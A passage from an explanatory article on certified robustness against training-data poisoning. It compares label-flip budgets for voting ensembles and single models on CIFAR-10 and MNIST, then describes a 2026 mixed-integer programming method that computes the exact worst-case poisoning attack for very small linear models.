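| Dataset | Few voters | Many voters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 voters) | 173 flips (1,000 voters) |
| MNIST | 356 flips (12 voters) | 82 flips (1,200 voters) |

These budgets are small, about 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 0.6% of the MNIST labels, but the results undermine the assumption that a strong guarantee requires a huge number of models. In some tests, splitting the data didn't help. A single model on MNIST 1–7 had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best voting ensemble had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single model kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. With Levine and Feizi's certificate, 1,000 voters can't withstand more than 500 flips, even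 if they all agree.

On CIFAR-10, certification took about 5 seconds per test image with 50 voters and just under two minutes with 500. At those rates, the full test set of 10,000 images would take between 14 hours and two weeks. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and a real network can behave differently. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested finite networks, but this was so slow that they used only CIFAR-10 and a few voters. The image features came from networks pretrained without labels, so the results don't cover an attacker who can alter the images.

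### Exact certification of a whole training run

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026) covers attackers who change inputs, labels or both. It turns the entire training run into one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each sample records whether the attacker changes it. Equations describe every gradient step, and further yes-or-no variables record which test inputs the final model gets wrong. A solver then looks for the permitted changes that cause the most errors.

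The solver tracks the best attack found so far and a limit that no attack can exceed. When the two meet, the defender knows the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though it may be too pessimistic. Earlier methods of this type calculated only such limits, by estimating at every step how far an attacker could have moved the weights. On the small datasets in this study, those limits were so loose that they certified 0% accuracy.

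So far, the exact method works only on very small problems. The researchers trained models with a single linear layer on 80 to 320 points and gave the solver one hour on eight processor threads. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, it found the proven worst case for up to five label flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion to choose six.

The certificate also applies only to one random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer retrains with a different seed, they need a new certificate.
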